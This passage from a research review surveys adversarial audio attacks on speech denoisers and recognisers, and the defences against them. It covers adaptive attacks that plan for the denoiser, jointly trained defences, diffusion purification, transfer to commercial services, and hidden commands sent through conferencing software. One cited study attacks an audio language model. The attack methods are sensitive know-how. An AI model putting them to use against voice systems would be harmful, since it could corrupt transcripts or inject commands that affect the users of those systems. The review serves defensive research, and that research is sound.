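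The evidence for neural denoisers is more mixed. In *Perceptual-Based Deep-Learning Denoiser as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems*, Sreeram, Mehlman and colleagues (2021) put a version of Demucs in front of a DeepSpeech recogniser. They fine-tuned a public denoiser with a loss that models how different two recordings sound to people. They tested it against the Kenansville attack, which requires no knowledge of the recogniser and removes the weakest frequency components of the speech, a change people hardly notice.

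At an SNR of 20 dB, measured between the speech and the attacker's change, the attack raised WER from 9.92% to 27.69%. The denoiser lowered it to 19.93%, undoing a little under half of the increase. Most of that improvement came from the public denoiser, which reached 21.73% without the extra training. Without an attack, the denoiser raised WER only slightly, from 9.92% to 10.03%. But the attack was not designed to take the denoiser into account, and Sreeram and colleagues left tests against attackers with full knowledge to future work.

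Denoising can fail even against an attack that was not designed to survive it. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) tested the denoiser FRCRN on perturbations that hide a speaker's identity from software. The denoised recordings had about the same sound quality, speaker recognition errors and WER as the attacked ones, so the denoiser had left the perturbations largely in place. These perturbations target speaker recognition rather than speech recognition, but the result shows that a denoiser trained on ordinary noise does not remove every small adversarial perturbation. This may be because a good denoiser barely changes speech that is nearly clean, and a recording with a quiet perturbation is nearly clean.

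### Attackers who plan for the denoiser

After seeing that denoising removed their perturbations, Jayashankar and colleagues built an attack to withstand it. With f as the recogniser, g as the denoiser and t as the target sentence, they searched for the perturbation δ that minimized

ℓ(f(x + δ), t) + β ℓ(f(g(x + δ)), t)

The first term is small when the recogniser outputs the target sentence from the original audio, and the second is small when it does so from the denoised audio. β sets their balance. An attacker who doesn't know whether the operator has turned denoising on could use the same recording either way.

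For g, Jayashankar and colleagues chose spectral subtraction, a simple classical method that estimates the noise spectrum and subtracts it from the recording. The new perturbations survived spectral subtraction and, fairly well, other noise reduction methods, including logMMSE, which the search had not used. They give no success rates for this test either. They did not try neural denoisers because they expected that attackers could plan for those in the same way.

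Designing an attack to overcome a defence can take a lot of computing time. One study tried to make its attack withstand both denoising and the study's own defence, which randomly switches off parts of the recogniser, but the search did not finish in a reasonable time.

Research on neural codecs shows that the result can depend on the choice of attack. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, a perturbation computed for Whisper alone raised its WER from 5.25% to 38.46%. Passing the attacked recordings through the codec Mimi lowered WER to 8.94%, compared with 19.59% for MP3 compression.

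A codec is harder for an attacker to plan for than most denoisers because it rounds its internal values to the nearest entry in a fixed list. Rounding has no useful gradient, and neural denoisers usually don't have such a step. An attacker can get around it by replacing the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries during the search, then sharpening the weights until the average is close to ordinary rounding. Attacks computed this way caused far more errors and largely removed the advantage of the compression settings that had looked best.

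### A test of the whole cascade

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) tested a denoiser followed by a recogniser against an attacker who knew both models. The recogniser was a neural network trained on 960 hours of read English. The denoiser was a version of TasNet, a network for separating sounds. They trained it to remove adversarial perturbations, computed for the recogniser alone, instead of background noise. It should therefore have been better prepared for an attack than an ordinary noise suppressor.

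The attacker computed gradients through the denoiser and the recogniser together. For each of 100 recordings, the attacker tried to make the recogniser output a different sentence of similar length. A limit set the most that any sample could change, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. If the speech has a typical amplitude of 0.1, a perturbation that uses the whole of a 0.01 limit is only 20 dB quieter than the speech, so people might hear it. At a limit of 0.1, the perturbation could be as loud as the speech.

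The table shows WER after a 500-step search. A good defence keeps WER low against the true text and high against the attacker's text. All the defended systems also add slight random noise (standard deviation 0.001) before any other processing.

| Defence | No attack | Limit 0.01, true text | Limit 0.01, attacker's text | Limit 0.1, true text | Limit 0.1, attacker's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
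| None | 4.53% | 97.81% | 40.71% | 100.59% | 16.47% |
| Random noise only | 4.78% | 101.41% | 16.37% | 101.22% | 17.19% |
| Separately trained denoiser | 4.63% | 94.05% | 55.40% | 92.44% | 71.96% |
| Recogniser trained against attacks, no denoiser | 4.97% | 68.84% | 91.07% | 101.95% | 10.03% |
| Denoiser and recogniser trained together against attacks | 5.17% | 62.36% | 97.94% | 96.25% | 48.92% |
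| Denoiser trained against attacks on the cascade, recogniser frozen | 5.70% | 25.40% | 100.05% | 82.84% | 93.23% |

At a limit of 0.01, the separately trained denoiser reduced WER against the true text only from 97.81% to 94.05%. It made the transcript match the attacker's sentence less closely, but the recogniser would still have got nearly every word the user said wrong.

A shorter attack would have made this denoiser look much more effective. With seven search steps instead of 500, the word error rate was 63.63% without a defence and 40.61% with the denoiser. The longer search mostly found ways around the denoiser that the shorter one had missed.

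### Training the denoiser against the attacker

Joshi and colleagues then continued training the denoiser as part of the cascade. With φ for the denoiser's weights, θ for the recogniser's weights, y for the correct text and J for the recogniser's loss, the objective is

min over φ, θ of the average of J(f(g(x + δ\*, φ), θ), y)

where δ\* is the perturbation within the limit that makes J as large as possible for the current weights. In practice, a short attack on the cascade finds an approximate δ\* for each recording. Training then changes the weights so that the recogniser gets closer to the correct text in spite of that perturbation. The next attack faces the changed weights and has to find a new weakness. In the most successful version, θ stays fixed and only the denoiser changes.

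Joint training differs from the earlier training in two ways. First, its training data includes perturbations that still work after denoising, which are the ones an attacker who knows the cascade looks for. The separately trained denoiser had seen only perturbations that fooled the recogniser without it. Second, the new loss penalises errors that change the text. The separately trained denoiser was trained to match the sound of the original recording, so a small remaining error added little to its loss even if it changed a word. The experiment changed both at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

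At a limit of 0.01, the version with the frozen recogniser reduced WER to 25.40%. This is a large improvement, but the transcript of a five-word request such as "Cancel my appointment on Friday" would still contain more than one error on average. The attacker's sentence no longer appeared in the output, which had a WER of 100.05% when measured against that sentence.

Every test attack was targeted, so it destroyed the user's words only as a side effect of inserting others. These results may therefore understate the damage an untargeted attack could do. An attacker who only wanted to spoil the transcript could optimise the attack for that and might push WER well above 25%.

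It is unclear why freezing the recogniser worked so much better than training both models. Joshi and colleagues expected freezing to preserve accuracy on ordinary speech and to need less training, because the denoiser is the smaller network. But without an attack, the word error rate was slightly higher, at 5.70% compared with 5.17% when they trained both. The advantage may come from more efficient training.

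The protection largely failed at a limit of 0.1, where WER against the true text was still 82.84%. The training attacks, at least those on the recogniser alone, used limits between 0.0001 and 0.02, so this attack was probably at least five times larger than any in training. Joshi and colleagues point out that such perturbations are very easy to hear and that random noise this loud would also cause many errors. The best defence still blocked most of the attacker's sentence, with a WER of 93.23% against the target, compared with 16.47% for the undefended system. A voice agent would get a useless transcript but be unlikely to act on the attacker's command.

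The best defence reduced mean WER against seven-step attacks from 57.9% to 35.6%. The abstract mistakenly calls this 22.3-point change an "increase", while the results section correctly calls it a "decrease". For 500-step attacks, the abstract reports a mean decrease of 45.08 percentage points, but this combines a fall of 72 points at a limit of 0.01 with one of only 18 points at 0.1.

In *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern on a simpler task, recognising single spoken digits. Under a 70-step attack that accounted for the defence, accuracy was 1% with a separately trained denoiser, the same as with no defence, and 41% with a denoiser trained against attacks on the whole system. They stopped that training after 1,000 steps, and a longer run might have done better.

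### Adding noise and then removing it

Wu and colleagues got better results with diffusion purification. Their system, AudioPure, adds random noise to the recording to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Accuracy on digits was 97% without an attack. Under the 70-step attack it was 84%, twice that of the jointly trained denoiser.

The best amount of added noise depends on the strength of the attack, which an operator can't know in advance. Against a ten-step attack with a quiet perturbation, limited to 0.002, accuracy was 94% with one step of added noise but fell to 67% with ten steps, because the extra noise also covered the speech. With a perturbation eight times larger, accuracy was 0% with one step of added noise and 69% with five.

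Wu and colleagues also ran a test that is missing for diffusion enhancers like SGMSE+. They let the attacker average gradients over several draws of the random noise, and accuracy barely changed. This is encouraging for diffusion as a defence, but it doesn't show that SGMSE+ would resist the same attack, because SGMSE+ also receives the recording without the added noise. The test also only involved telling ten digits apart, which is much easier than transcribing a sentence.

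Sentences were much harder. In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to 900 English sentences and DeepSpeech. They computed the attack on the recogniser alone, with targets such as "switch off internet connection". For sentences of three to four seconds, the attack succeeded 91% of the time without purification and never with two steps of added noise.

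This success rate counts only exact copies of the target sentence. Purification mostly failed to recover the user's words. For the same sentences, the recogniser got 86% of characters right before the attack, 21% under attack, and 40% after purification. Purification also reduced accuracy on unattacked recordings from 86% to 67%. Kühne and colleagues' conclusion that two steps can "completely defend" against the attack is true only if the operator's sole concern is blocking the attacker's sentence.

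Purification may protect a system mainly through the noise it adds, rather than the denoising that follows. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AudioPure on systems that check whether speakers are who they claim to be. Error rates under attack were very similar with and without the denoising step, so most of the benefit came from the added noise.

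Recognisers may behave differently from voice checks because they need every word. The random noise that Joshi and colleagues added gave no protection by itself, but it was faint. The noise schedule that Kühne and colleagues used implies that two steps of purification add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.017, which is 17 times as much. Noise that loud can disrupt a perturbation, but the diffusion model in their experiment did not then restore the speech well enough for the recogniser to transcribe it.

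### Tests on newer recognisers

Many companies train a public recogniser such as Whisper further on their own data and keep the result private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker with only the public version can still disrupt the private one. Their untargeted perturbations were 27 dB quieter than the speech, or about 4.5% of its amplitude. They tested two cleaning methods, CleanUNet (a standard neural denoiser) and the purification method of Kühne and colleagues, on further-trained versions of Whisper-medium.

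| System | Portuguese, no attack | Portuguese, attack | Polish, no attack | Polish, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12.5% | 83.6% | 9.6% | 86.7% |
| CleanUNet denoiser | 14.2% | 62.5% | 10.9% | 64.2% |
| Diffusion purification | 29.4% | 54.4% | 23.1% | 51.8% |
| Recogniser trained against attacks on itself | 16.1% | 42.9% | 12.9% | 44.0% |
| TransferBreaker | 15.1% | 21.7% | 12.0% | 24.2% |

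CleanUNet reduced WER under attack by more than 20 percentage points in both languages, with little harm to ordinary speech, so Nafez and colleagues are a little harsh in writing that it "fails to mitigate" the attack. Still, WER remained above 60%, which is useless in practice, even though the attacker had not planned for the denoiser. Purification removed somewhat more of the damage but more than doubled the errors in unattacked recordings, which few operators would accept because most callers are not attackers.

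TransferBreaker trains the recogniser instead of altering the audio, partly on perturbations computed for the public model. This training closely matches the attack in the table, so the comparison favours TransferBreaker. An attacker who trained a substitute recogniser with the same method and attacked that raised WER on Portuguese from 21.7% to 44.7%. With full access to the private model, the attacker raised it to 58.3%. CleanUNet and purification were not tested against these stronger attacks, which would probably have made their results worse too.

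CleanUNet's modest effect seems to conflict with the 2020 finding that denoising often removed a perturbation completely. The attackers' goals may explain much of the difference. The 2020 attack was targeted, so weakening the perturbation could easily make it fail, while an untargeted attack can still do considerable damage with what remains after denoising. Kühne and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since purification removed the attacker's sentence without restoring the user's.

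An untargeted attack can also produce text that looks normal. In a Portuguese example from Nafez and colleagues, someone says that a train arrived ten minutes late, and Whisper outputs a subtitle credit thanking people for watching. The attacker did not choose those words, but a program processing the transcript would have no obvious sign of an error.

### Attacks that do not add noise

In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked recognisers without adding a perturbation to the recording. They used a neural network to turn the speech into a series of features that describe its sounds. They then made small changes to those features until Whisper-small incorrectly transcribed the new recording that a vocoder, a speech-generating model, produced from them.

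Ten volunteers heard no difference between the original and attacked recordings in 86% of pairs. When they transcribed the attacked recordings, their word error rate (WER) was 5.47%, so people could still understand the words. The recogniser's WER was only 6.6% on speech that the vocoder rebuilt without an attack, so the vocoder did not cause the recogniser's errors.

With Whisper-small as the recogniser, AudioPure reduced the WER under an ordinary additive attack from 61.06% to 8.38%, close to the 6.17% for purified recordings that nobody had attacked. Under the feature attack, it reduced WER only from 75.43% to 70.86%. A filter that removes high frequencies did little better, at 68.39%. Purification failed against the feature attack even though the attacker had not used AudioPure in the search, which should be the easiest case for the defence.

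Liao and colleagues attribute the result to their changes being part of the generated speech, not a layer of noise on top of it. A model that removes noise and keeps speech would then keep the changes too. The size of the changes may also matter. The researchers limited all attacks by estimated sound quality instead of by how much the waveform changed, and the vocoder may have changed it far more than the additive attack did. A fixed amount of random noise would be less likely to cover such large changes.

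The experiments did not include an ordinary enhancement model such as Demucs or CleanUNet. Such a model would probably remove little of the attack, since the attacked recordings sound like clean speech, but it also rebuilds the waveform and might happen to disrupt the attack that way.

### When the denoiser is one more target

A denoiser is most likely to help when the attacker has a copy of the recogniser but not of the denoiser. Suppose the clinic transcribes its calls with Whisper, whose weights are public, behind a commercial voice isolation model. An attacker can compute a perturbation for Whisper but cannot calculate what the denoiser will do to it. The denoiser might well stop an attempt to insert a sentence into the transcript, but it would be less reliable against an attacker who only wants the transcript to be wrong.

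If the denoiser is public and the recogniser is private, however, adding the denoiser makes the recogniser easier to attack. The attacker can target the denoiser alone, as Schwarzer et al. and Makarov et al. did, instead of computing a perturbation on some other recogniser and hoping that it transfers.

If both models are public, an attacker can attack either the denoiser alone or the whole cascade. Joshi and colleagues' method of training the denoiser should help in both cases, because it searches for any perturbation that raises the recogniser's loss, and an attack that makes the denoiser output gibberish does that too. They did not test it against an attack on the denoiser alone. The training also optimises the sound only for the recogniser, so it does not guarantee what a person listening to the output would hear.

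This kind of training requires the weights of both models, and the operator would probably have to repeat it after replacing either one. A LiveKit developer who combines a Krisp denoiser with another company's recogniser could not do it, because they have neither set of weights.

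## Would these attacks work outside the laboratory?

An attacker who alters a recording and uploads it to a service that runs a known open denoiser faces almost the same conditions as researchers do in the laboratory. A live call is much harder to attack because the perturbation may have to cross a room, the denoiser's weights may be secret, and the attacker doesn't know exactly what the caller will say. Codecs and other software also alter the sound along the way. Researchers have tested how these obstacles affect attacks on recognisers far more than attacks on denoisers.

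### Sound passing through a room

A room adds weaker, delayed copies of a perturbation δ, so the denoiser receives r ∗ δ, where r is again the room's impulse response. Small delays matter because the perturbation has to line up with the speech. A delay of half a millisecond, in which sound travels about 17 centimetres, puts the troughs of a 1,000-hertz wave where its peaks would have been.

Schwarzer and colleagues simulated a room by applying one impulse response to the speech, the background noise and the perturbation. The attacker knew the impulse response and could allow for it, but hiding the perturbation became harder. In the main experiment, the attacker could turn down any frequency bin that exceeded the masking threshold. In the simulated room, the attacker had to search for a perturbation that would be below the threshold after the room had changed it, and a room's effect generally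 can't be reversed exactly. One such search had not finished after three hours.

The researchers therefore loosened the limit from 12 to 6 dB below the masking threshold, which allows perturbations with twice the amplitude. This made the speech crackle slightly. They think people would barely notice it in real settings, but their listening test used a stricter limit of 16 dB, so it doesn't cover these louder perturbations.

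Under the looser limit, the attack still made Demucs, FRCRN and MP-SENet fail. It failed against Full-SubNet+ because the room made that model's exploding gradients worse. The main simulation mixed artificial impulse responses with recorded ones. With only recorded responses, denoising still lowered STOI by more than 0.4 when the background SNR was 30 dB or less, but the attack depended more on background noise than in the mixed simulation.

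These perturbations were tested only in simulation, not played through a loudspeaker. The simulation gives the attacker two advantages that someone with a loudspeaker across the room from the clinic patient would not have. It uses the same impulse response for every sound, which places the attacker's loudspeaker at the mouth of the person speaking, because an impulse response depends on where the sound comes from. It also starts the perturbation at exactly the right moment.

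Attacks on recognisers have worked when played aloud. Liao and colleagues played 100 sentences to a phone from a loudspeaker indoors. WER was 78.23% for the attacked versions and 7.45% for the originals, so playback alone caused few errors. But one loudspeaker played the speech and the attack as a single recording, which avoids the timing problem. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) played four seconds of computed noise from a laptop to Qwen2-Audio, an open language model that takes sound as input. In one set of tests, the attack worked 70% of the time, and more often when the search for the attack had accounted for random noise.

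A perturbation usually has to be louder to survive playback. People can typically hear over-the-air attacks on recognisers, according to *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026).

### Unknown model weights

Perturbations that Schwarzer and colleagues computed for one denoiser had almost no effect on the other three. Those three still raised STOI by 0.03 to 0.08, compared with about 0.04 without an attack. The perturbations failed to transfer even though the denoisers had similar training data, so keeping the weights secret seems to give real protection against well-hidden perturbations.

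The researchers then made the test easier for the attacker by computing perturbations on two versions of Demucs, trying them on a third, and raising the limit by 12 dB to the full masking threshold. Speech quality fell a little, and fell more with background noise and reverberation, but the speech stayed intelligible.

Louder perturbations might transfer better. Schwarzer and colleagues cite Dong and colleagues for this, but the evidence is thin because Dong and colleagues reported poor transfer.

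Whether an attack computed for one recogniser works on another depends on the models and the kind of attack. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations for the recogniser Wav2Vec 2.0. These perturbations raised the word error rate of HuBERT, a similar model, from about 2% to as much as 19%, but had almost no effect on Whisper, which has a different design.

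### Speech the attacker does not know in advance

Universal perturbations, which would work on any speech, did little damage to denoisers when Schwarzer and colleagues kept them inaudible, even though using the same background noise and room for every sentence favoured the attack. To be inaudible under every sentence, a perturbation has to stay below the lowest masking threshold that any of the sentences gives in each bin. A loud vowel in one sentence does not help if another sentence has a pause at that moment, because little except the background noise can then mask the perturbation.

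Universal attacks on recognisers face the same trade-off. They need a much larger perturbation than attacks on speaker recognition do, according to *DUAP* (2026), and *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes the resulting noise as excessive. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) points out that many also need precise alignment with the speech, which is impractical when someone may start talking at any moment.

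In *AudiDoS*, Gong, Ramos and colleagues (2019) dealt with the alignment problem by randomly shifting the perturbation in time while they computed it, so they could play it continuously near a device. In a real-world test, a model that recognises single spoken words made errors 78% of the time, compared with 48% for random noise of the same strength. However, noise that causes 48% errors is already a serious disturbance, and the attackers had full access to the model.

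Without a hidden universal perturbation, an attacker on a live call has to know the speech in advance or predict it. Neural Voice Camouflage, a privacy system from 2022, uses the last two seconds of speech to predict and compute a sound that will disrupt whatever comes next, at about the volume of normal background noise, according to Columbia Engineering. Science News Explores' *A new audio system confuses smart devices that try to eavesdrop* reports that the system also performed well against recognisers designed to subtract background noise. This suggests that ordinary noise removal may not stop a live attack, although the attack did not target the noise removal itself.

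Xie and colleagues went further and predicted the words. Their attack transcribes the first one to four seconds of a sentence, and a language model, Llama 3 8B, predicts how the sentence continues. A neural network then turns the sound and the text into a three-second perturbation, 20 dB quieter than the speech.

At best, the attack using text raised the word error rate (WER) of Wav2Vec 2.0 from 2% to 35.6%. The same network without text reached 15.2%, and a universal perturbation reached 17.4%. But the 35.6% result assumes that the perturbation is ready the moment the attacker stops listening, and computing it took 0.6 seconds on average. In the eight tests with a delay of half a second or one second, WER ranged from 11% to 21% and averaged 18.1%, compared with 15.6% without text and 13.1% for the universal perturbation. With a realistic delay, the text added only about 2.5 percentage points.

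It is also unclear whether predicting the right words helps the attack. When Xie and colleagues replaced the predicted words with a transcript of the words that actually followed, the attack did worse in all four tests without a delay. They conclude that the text helps even if it doesn't match what the person says next.

The study did not include a denoiser, and nobody has shown that the method would work on one. An attacker who guesses that the patient will say "Friday" still doesn't have her exact waveform, without knowing when she will say it or at what pitch.

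### Codecs and other processing on the way

Schwarzer and colleagues left codecs, automatic gain control and loudspeaker distortion out of their simulation, and acknowledge that any of these could weaken the perturbation. Codecs may be the biggest problem for a well-hidden attack, because formats such as MP3 tend to discard sound below the masking threshold. Gain control may weaken the attack less, because it turns the speech and the perturbation up or down together. The main studies of attacks on denoisers did not test codecs or gain control, so these are only expectations.

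For recognisers, direct evidence comes from *When Evil Calls* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), which studied attacks sent through conferencing software. This software compresses sound, suppresses noise, filters out some frequencies and loses packets. The researchers first sent eight earlier attacks through Zoom, with ten samples of each. Six attacks failed every time and one worked once. The eighth always worked, but its perturbation had to be louder, with an SNR of 9.4 dB relative to the original sound instead of 15.3 dB.

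The TAINT attack hides a command such as "open the door" in a siren, a passing aeroplane or another sound that might occur during a meeting. The attackers knew nothing about the recogniser's internals and saw only its final transcripts. They tested candidate sounds through the conferencing software, so their search could adapt to the software's processing even though they could not inspect it.

TAINT succeeded with all ten samples in all 20 combinations of five conferencing programs (Zoom, Microsoft Teams, Skype, Webex and Google Meet) and four speech services (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM). No sample needed more than 1,500 queries. For Google's service, the average SNR was 16.7 dB, so the perturbation had about 15% of the amplitude of the sound that hid it. In a study with 95 listeners, almost none could make out the commands, although 48% thought someone was talking in the Skype sample.

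The attack was less reliable when the sound also had to cross a room. In the tests below, a portable loudspeaker played the sound from a Zoom meeting to a device running Google Assistant.

| Setting | Distance | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting room | 0.5 m | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Meeting room | 1 m | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Meeting room | 1.5 m | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
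| Meeting room, another participant talking | 0.5 m | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Bedroom, television on | 0.5 m | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

When another participant was talking, each of the ten samples worked within ten attempts. An attacker who can keep trying may therefore succeed, but repeated sirens in a meeting would probably attract attention.

Liu and colleagues targeted the recogniser and examined noise suppression only as an obstacle on the path to it. They sent a tone of rising pitch through each program and found that Skype, and to some extent Teams, sharply reduced a narrow range of frequencies. They attribute this to noise suppression treating the tone as noise. They then kept their perturbations within frequencies that would get through. They did not compare the attack with suppression on and off, so the separate effect of suppression is unknown.

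### Commercial services without any queries

Some attackers don't need to test a service before attacking it. In *Disappeared Command*, Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022), who worked at Tencent, computed attacks on a small recogniser they built with open software. They then tried the same sounds on Chinese speech services from iFlytek, Tencent and Baidu, and report a success rate of 81.57%.

The 81.57% figure is the average share of Chinese characters that the services recognised as intended, not the share of commands that worked. A four-character command with one wrong character counts as 75%, even though a device might ignore it. If errors were independent across characters, only about 44% of four-character commands would be recognised entirely correctly (0.8157⁴). Errors probably cluster in the harder commands, so the true share could be higher.

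Playing the sounds through a small loudspeaker about 15 centimetres from a phone reduced the rate only to 74.95%. On real applications, such as voice input in the messaging app WeChat, the researchers often had to play a sound several times before the application recognised the whole command correctly, and some commands rarely worked.

These attacks probably transferred because the sounds kept many of the spoken command's low-frequency features, which any good recogniser has learned to detect. Those features also made the hidden commands easier for people to understand. Three of ten volunteers recognised hidden content on a second hearing. None did after the researchers masked it with piano notes and other music, but the music lowered the attack's success rate to 69.27%, or 60.64% after playback. Attacks that make a denoiser destroy speech have no obvious equivalent of these shared features,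 which may be one reason they transfer so badly.

Xu and colleagues did not examine noise suppression in the services or on the phones. Their results and those of Liu and colleagues are good evidence that attacks can work despite processing that the attacker cannot inspect, but they don't show that the enhancement stage was the weak point, or even that every service had an enhancement stage.

A query-based attack on a commercial denoiser is still conceivable. Some services let developers retrieve the cleaned audio, which gives an attacker much more information than a transcript. At two to three seconds per query, 1,500 queries would take about an hour, but changing a denoiser's output may need many more queries than hiding a command from a listener. Schwarzer and colleagues call for research on such black-box attacks but did not try one.

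### Evidence from products in service

A search of research papers and the web on 6 December 2026 found no demonstration of an attack on the enhancement stage of a product in use. Schwarzer and colleagues used denoisers they had downloaded, and Makarov and colleagues trained their own. Zhou and colleagues came closer to everyday conditions by triggering their backdoor with smartphone recordings, but they had planted it themselves in research models. Their attack avoids most of the obstacles an attacker would face on a live call, but the attacker has to corrupt the model before anyone installs it.

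The search did not cover news archives or databases of security incidents, so it may have missed reports of real attacks. Victims might also fail to recognise an attack. If one caused a denoiser to turn a patient's request into gibberish, the clinic would probably blame a bad connection.

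## Is it safer to leave the enhancement stage out?

Switching off the denoiser removes the risk of perturbations computed for it and backdoors hidden in it. With a modern recogniser and a single speaker, this often improves the transcript too. The denoiser is more useful when other people are talking nearby, or when a voice agent has to decide whether the caller is speaking.

### Forty comparisons, all worse

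EkaCare, an Indian health software company, runs a transcription program for medical consultations, mostly on devices whose operating systems often suppress noise by default. *When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether denoising helps, using 500 recordings of mock consultations by company employees. The researchers added hospital background noise, short bursts such as beeps and door slams, or a steady hiss, each type at three levels. Four speech recognisers transcribed the original and noisy recordings, with and without the denoiser MetricGAN+.

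The error measure was a "semantic" word error rate, which treats "5mg" and "five milligrams" as the same. The table shows two of the ten conditions.

| Recogniser | Background noise at 10 dB SNR, raw | Same, denoised | Loudest hiss, raw | Same, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.82% | 25.83% | 16.19% | 51.11% |
| Parakeet | 10.86% | 16.79% | 15.58% | 27.48% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.34% | 12.32% | 11.2% | 57.77% |
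| Parrotlet-a | 4.22% | 9.24% | 7.69% | 22.46% |

MetricGAN+ increased transcription errors in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points, with a median of 3.3. The average increase was largest for hiss, at 16.2 points, compared with 4.3 for background noise and 3.1 for short bursts. Parrotlet-a is EkaCare's own recogniser, built for Indian healthcare, so its low error rates on EkaCare's recordings are unsurprising. They do not affect the main result, which compares each recogniser's errors with and without enhancement.

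Chondhekar and colleagues propose two causes. Modern recognisers may already cope with noise because their training data included a lot of it (Whisper's covered 680,000 hours of varied recordings), so a denoiser could remove faint details of speech that the recogniser would have used. The denoiser may also add artefacts, such as smeared frequencies and abrupt breaks, that listeners may not notice but recognisers trained on natural speech may handle badly. The experiment did not separate the two causes, though one result points to artefacts. MetricGAN+ added 1.3 to 3.2 points of error even on the original recordings, where it had little noise to remove.

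The study covers only one denoiser, a 2021 model trained to raise PESQ, a speech quality score. The noise was artificial and never louder than the speech. Given these limits, Chondhekar and colleagues advise against using such denoising by default in medical transcription but do not conclude that enhancement is always harmful.

### Why a denoiser can help one recogniser and hurt another

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Intelligibility-Guided Observation Addition for Noisy ASR*, tested a stronger denoiser, a version of MP-SENet, with three recognisers. They trained the denoiser on VoiceBank-DEMAND, then tested it on unseen recordings from that dataset and on CHiME-4, which includes real recordings from buses, cafés and streets.

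| Recogniser | VoiceBank-DEMAND, raw | Denoised | CHiME-4 real, raw | Denoised | Blend of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large | 3.12% | 2.34% | 6.48% | 15.75% | 5.86% |
| Parakeet | 2.18% | 1.52% | 6.22% | 14.72% | 5.55% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 11.39% | 8.09% | 42.24% | 30.91% | 24.03% |

The denoiser helped all three recognisers on the kind of data it was trained on. On the CHiME-4 recordings, it more than doubled the errors of Whisper and Parakeet but helped wav2vec 2.0, which is more sensitive to noise. All three received the same denoised audio, with the same artefacts. This suggests that both proposed causes matter: a recogniser that already copes with noise gains too little from denoising to make up for the harm the artefacts do.

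The results also suggest another reason for the medical findings. The MetricGAN+ model in that study was also trained on VoiceBank, so Indian medical consultations were probably as different from its training data as CHiME-4 was from MP-SENet's.

The last column shows a way to recover most of the loss. The method mixes raw sound y with denoised sound x̂ according to the recogniser's confidence in its transcript of each:

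mix = S · y + (1 − S) · x̂, where S = conf(y) / (conf(y) + conf(x̂))

If the confidence is 0.9 for the raw sound and 0.6 for the denoised sound, S is 0.6. The mix then contains 60% of the raw sound, which restores some of the speech the denoiser removed, and 40% of the denoised sound, which makes the artefacts quieter. But the recogniser has to run three times per recording, and an attacker can still target the denoiser. With the weaker denoiser Demucs, blending gave Whisper a slightly higher error rate on real CHiME-4 recordings than no denoising at all (6.60% compared with 6.48%).

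A newer, larger enhancement model does not necessarily avoid the problem. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (Islam, Nahar and Hamid, 2026) tested SAM-Audio, Meta's general model for separating sounds, in front of five sizes of Whisper. The word error rate (WER) rose in all ten combinations of Whisper size and language. On noisy English, Whisper base's WER rose from 10.5% to 21.7%, although SAM-Audio had on average brought the signal closer to the clean original.

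Six of those ten comparisons are hard to interpret because WER was above 100% before any processing. For Whisper large-v3 on English it was 119%, while Li and colleagues measured single-digit error rates for a large Whisper model on noisy English. Something other than noise probably went wrong in those runs. In the other four comparisons, SAM-Audio raised WER by about 9 to 12 percentage points. Islam and colleagues tested only the smallest version of SAM-Audio, and they turned off an option that generates several candidates and picks the best.

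### Where enhancement still helps

Even a robust recogniser can fail in very loud noise. *Focus Then Listen* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that take sound as input, giving them an equal blend of enhanced and raw speech. When the noise had ten times the power of the speech, the denoiser SEMamba lowered Audio Flamingo 3's WER from 27.5% to 23.8%. When the speech had ten times the power of the noise, WER fell by only about 0.1 percentage points. SAM-Audio raised WER in the loudest noise, even with blending.

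Some generative enhancers do better. *Robust Speech Recognition with Schrödinger Bridge-Based Speech Enhancement* (Nasretdinov, Korostik and Jukić, 2025) reports that its enhancer cut WER by about 40% in noisy, reverberant recordings, which would reduce an error rate of 20% to 12%. The benefit depends heavily on the model. On speech recorded inside MRI scanners, *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026) found that one enhancer lowered WER in 11 of 15 comparisons and another in only five.

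Training the denoiser and recogniser together can also make enhancement improve accuracy instead of reducing it. Ashihara, Horiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition*, compared several systems on real CHiME-4 recordings. Their recogniser had a WER of 4.4% without enhancement and 5.5% behind a separately trained denoiser. An earlier system called IRIS, whose denoiser and recogniser were trained together, reached 3.9%. But the best result, 3.5%, came from training the recogniser further without any denoiser. An operator who can retrain the recogniser may therefore get better accuracy and a smaller attack surface by leaving the denoiser out. Customers of a commercial recognition service usually can't retrain the recogniser.

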